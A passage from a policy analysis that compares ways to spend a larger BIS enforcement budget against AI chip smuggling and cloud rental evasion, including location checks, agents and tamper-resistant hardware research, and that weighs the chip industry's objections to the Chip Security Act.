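Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, but stopped selling licensed H200s. A large buyer therefore pays $49,000 for a smuggled chip if the November rule on rentals works. If evaders can get around the rule, because cloud companies accept false ownership records or because evaders split their work among sites, the buyer pays $35,000.

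### Dividing the next $100 million

Both bills for fiscal 2027 would raise BIS's budget by more than $100 million. The table compares four uses of that sum by how much each $1 million adds to an evader's cost per H100e. All the middle figures are guesses.

| Use | Public money | Who else pays | When it works | Added cost per $1m: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud oversight | $25m a year | Cloud companies and chip sellers, for screening | 2027 | $0 | $700 | $1,400 |
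| Location checks with follow-up visits | $15m a year | Chipmakers and data centers | By end of 2027 | $0 | $170 | $600 |
| Agents and analysts | $45m a year | Exporters, for audits and fines | As BIS hires them | $5 | $30 | $78 |
| Test attacks and tamper-resistant designs | $15m once | Buyers or chipmakers, if production follows | Results in a year or two, chips in the 2030s | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The middle figure for cloud oversight assumes about 40 reviewers, costing $20 million a year, could raise the cost of renting from $35,000 to $49,000 by checking ownership records, power contracts and linked sites. The high figure assumes half as many would be enough. The low figure is zero because chip sellers' own screening may already keep large evaders out, or a court may strike down the rule.

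For location checks, $14 million would pay for 29 more overseas officers, and $1 million would pay for timing servers. If a visit cost the buyer $10,000 per missing chip, as assumed earlier, the expected cost per chip would be $2,500 if a quarter of silent chips led to a visit and $9,000 if nine in ten did. A smuggler who uses a new shell company for every order loses little when one is found out, so the low estimate is again zero. CSET's simulations can't narrow this range because they counted the chips detected, not the costs imposed.

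The low figure for agents is based on the cocaine result, in which a fifteenfold increase in imprisonment raised prices by 5–15%. Spending $100 million would add 206 enforcement positions to the present 299. If staffing had the same proportional effect on price as imprisonment, this would raise the price of a smuggled chip by only $500 to $1,300. The high figure is based on the assumption that the same money would raise seizures from one chip in ten to one in four, which would add $7,800 to the price.

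On the middle figures, cloud oversight gets money first because renting is the cheapest route for evaders if the rule has gaps. Location checks and agents both act on smuggling, so their effects add up. Location checks should be funded before agents because they cost less for the same effect. Once inspectors have visited every site on the list, however, more visits achieve little, and the remaining money should go to agents.

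With $25 million spent on oversight, renting would cost the evader $52,500. Location checks would add $2,500 to the cost of smuggling, and spending $45 million on agents would add another $1,350, bringing it to $52,850. The two routes would then cost nearly the same, as the theory's spending rule requires. The next table compares this mix with spending the whole budget on one use.

| Use of $100m | Evader pays if the rental rule leaks | Evader pays if sellers' screening already enforces it |
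|---|---|---|
| All to agents | $35,000 | $52,000 |
| All to cloud oversight | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| All to hardware research | $35,000 | $49,000 |
| The mix above | $52,500 | $52,850 |

The administration's request is closest to the first row, since nearly all of the new enforcement money would go to agents and their support. That would work well only if someone also enforced the rental rule. Kessler described the 38 engineers as technical support for enforcement, and they and some of the new agents could do part of the reviewing.

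### Research on a separate timetable

The $15 million for hardware research does not raise evaders' costs in 2027. Spending it on agents and reviewers instead would raise an evader's cost per chip by less than $1,000, so funding the research gives up little enforcement. The reason to spend it now is that the government would learn things useful for later chips.

A test of one chip design on the scale of the earlier example might cost about $5 million, a guess that includes buying the chips. Testing two designs would leave $5 million to start work on a tamper-evident enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne estimated would take 2 to 10 person-years. The Senate draft's $94 million in funds that don't expire would suit such multiyear work, though the draft doesn't assign the money to research.

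A test is a one-time expense, but agents cost money every year. At $45 million a year, agents would cost $225 million over five years, and ending the funding after the second year would let smuggling become cheaper again. Hardened chips would keep most of their protection without further public spending, but producing them could cost the $6 billion estimated earlier, far more than anything in BIS's budget. Hardware would still look cheap to a government that considered only its own budget, because buyers or chipmakers would pay for it unless Congress did.

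### What would change the ranking

| Change in one assumption | Effect on the division |
|---|---|
| Sellers' screening already keeps large evaders out of rented servers | Cloud oversight drops from first place to last, and its money goes to agents |
| Shell companies lose nothing when chips go silent | Agents overtake location checks, which serve only to produce leads |
| Commerce lets Nvidia sell H200s again at $40,000 | Only the first $7m, for cloud oversight, affects a buyer who can get them |
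| Chinese chips become plentiful at an effective $45,000 | Only the first $14m, for cloud oversight, has any effect |
| Tests show that a governed chip costs $4,000 to break | Hardware research moves ahead of agents for later chips |

The last row follows from the prices above. Smuggling a governed chip and breaking it would cost $53,000, less than Chinese-made chips, so it would become the cheapest route once evaders ran short of unprotected chips.

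The price of Chinese chips may be the least stable of these assumptions. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes the three bills. He says it shipped more than 300,000 in the same months of 2025, which is above Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 Ascend chips for that whole year. He and Kessler may be counting different products, since a shipment total can include weaker chips. If Huawei's output is growing that fast, the limit on what enforcement can achieve is falling while BIS hires.

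A 2027 budget should therefore leave some money uncommitted. Commerce will learn within months whether operators apply for rental licenses before the February deadline, and resale prices in China should show whether the operators' customers have turned to smugglers. BIS could more easily move $20 million from cloud reviewers to agents at midyear if it hired people who could do both jobs.

### Agents or hardware first

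Kessler told the committee that agents have more cases and leads than they can handle. More leads from location checks would therefore help little, and this is the best reason to hire agents before anything else. Agents can also follow evaders from one route to another, such as from smuggled servers in 2025 to false rental customers in 2027, while a chip designed in 2027 will still have the same protection in 2034. The figures above support part of this argument, because agents are the only option whose low estimate is above zero.

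But BIS can't turn $179 million into experienced investigators in a year, particularly if a stopgap lasts until March. New agents will also spend some of their time on aircraft parts and chemicals. A location check would reduce their workload as long as it raised few false alarms, and BIS should test this in one country before extending the check.

People who would fund hardware first argue that the stock of unprotected chips grows with every year of delay. A mechanism inside the chip also works in places where American agents can't go, and the chipmaker pays for most of it, so public money buys more.

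That argument is right about location checks, which need only software and a rule. It is premature for tamper-resistant chips, because nobody has measured what they cost to defeat and smugglers can sell unprotected chips for years. It makes sense to require location checks and pay for test attacks now, then use the results to decide whether to produce tamper-resistant chips. The government could shorten the wait at little cost by telling chipmakers in 2027 what level of protection would earn easier export licenses. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would allow this through faster licensing for chips with improved safeguards.

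### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia staff told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least where customers are willing.

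Trade associations also say data centers that some customers keep disconnected from outside networks for security cannot respond to a timing check. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the group campaigning for the bill, replies that such sites could use audits or certification instead. That solves the problem for honest customers, but it gives smugglers a reason to claim their site is disconnected. Commerce could limit this by requiring surprise audits of every site that uses the exception.

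Nvidia's slogan against the bill is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The campaigners answer that a timing check measures only how long a signal takes, reveals nothing about the work on the chip and runs in software that the owner controls. That answer is sound. The study of further safeguards is a better reason for concern, because it could lead to stronger mechanisms inside the chip, where a flaw might let an attacker in. Under the 2025 draft, Commerce must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it requires such mechanisms, but this does not guarantee that they will be secure.

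The objection with the most at stake is that the new bills could reduce sales. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The former congressman writing in Townhall voted for that law and expects buyers of AI chips to react to the new bills in the same way.

The precedent shows that a control can do more harm than good when buyers have other suppliers. But the Huawei shipments he cites took place in China, where American export controls already keep out the best American chips, so they are weak evidence of whether customers elsewhere would mind a location check. Evidence that data centers in Malaysia or the Gulf were choosing Huawei to avoid tracking would be much stronger.

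The check should be cheap. If Nvidia spent $25 million a year on it, a guess based on 50 engineers at $500,000 each, the cost would be about $6 per chip across 4 million chips. Hardened enclosures at $1,500 a chip would be a heavier burden, and the industry's warning deserves more weight there. The campaigners argue that tracking would increase sales, because Washington could safely license more exports to countries where smugglers operate. Under the 2025 draft, Commerce would only be asked to recommend such changes, so chipmakers would bear the cost before they knew whether the extra sales would follow. Tying the location rule to a published schedule of easier licenses would give them something in return, and would cost BIS little beyond the staff to process the applications.
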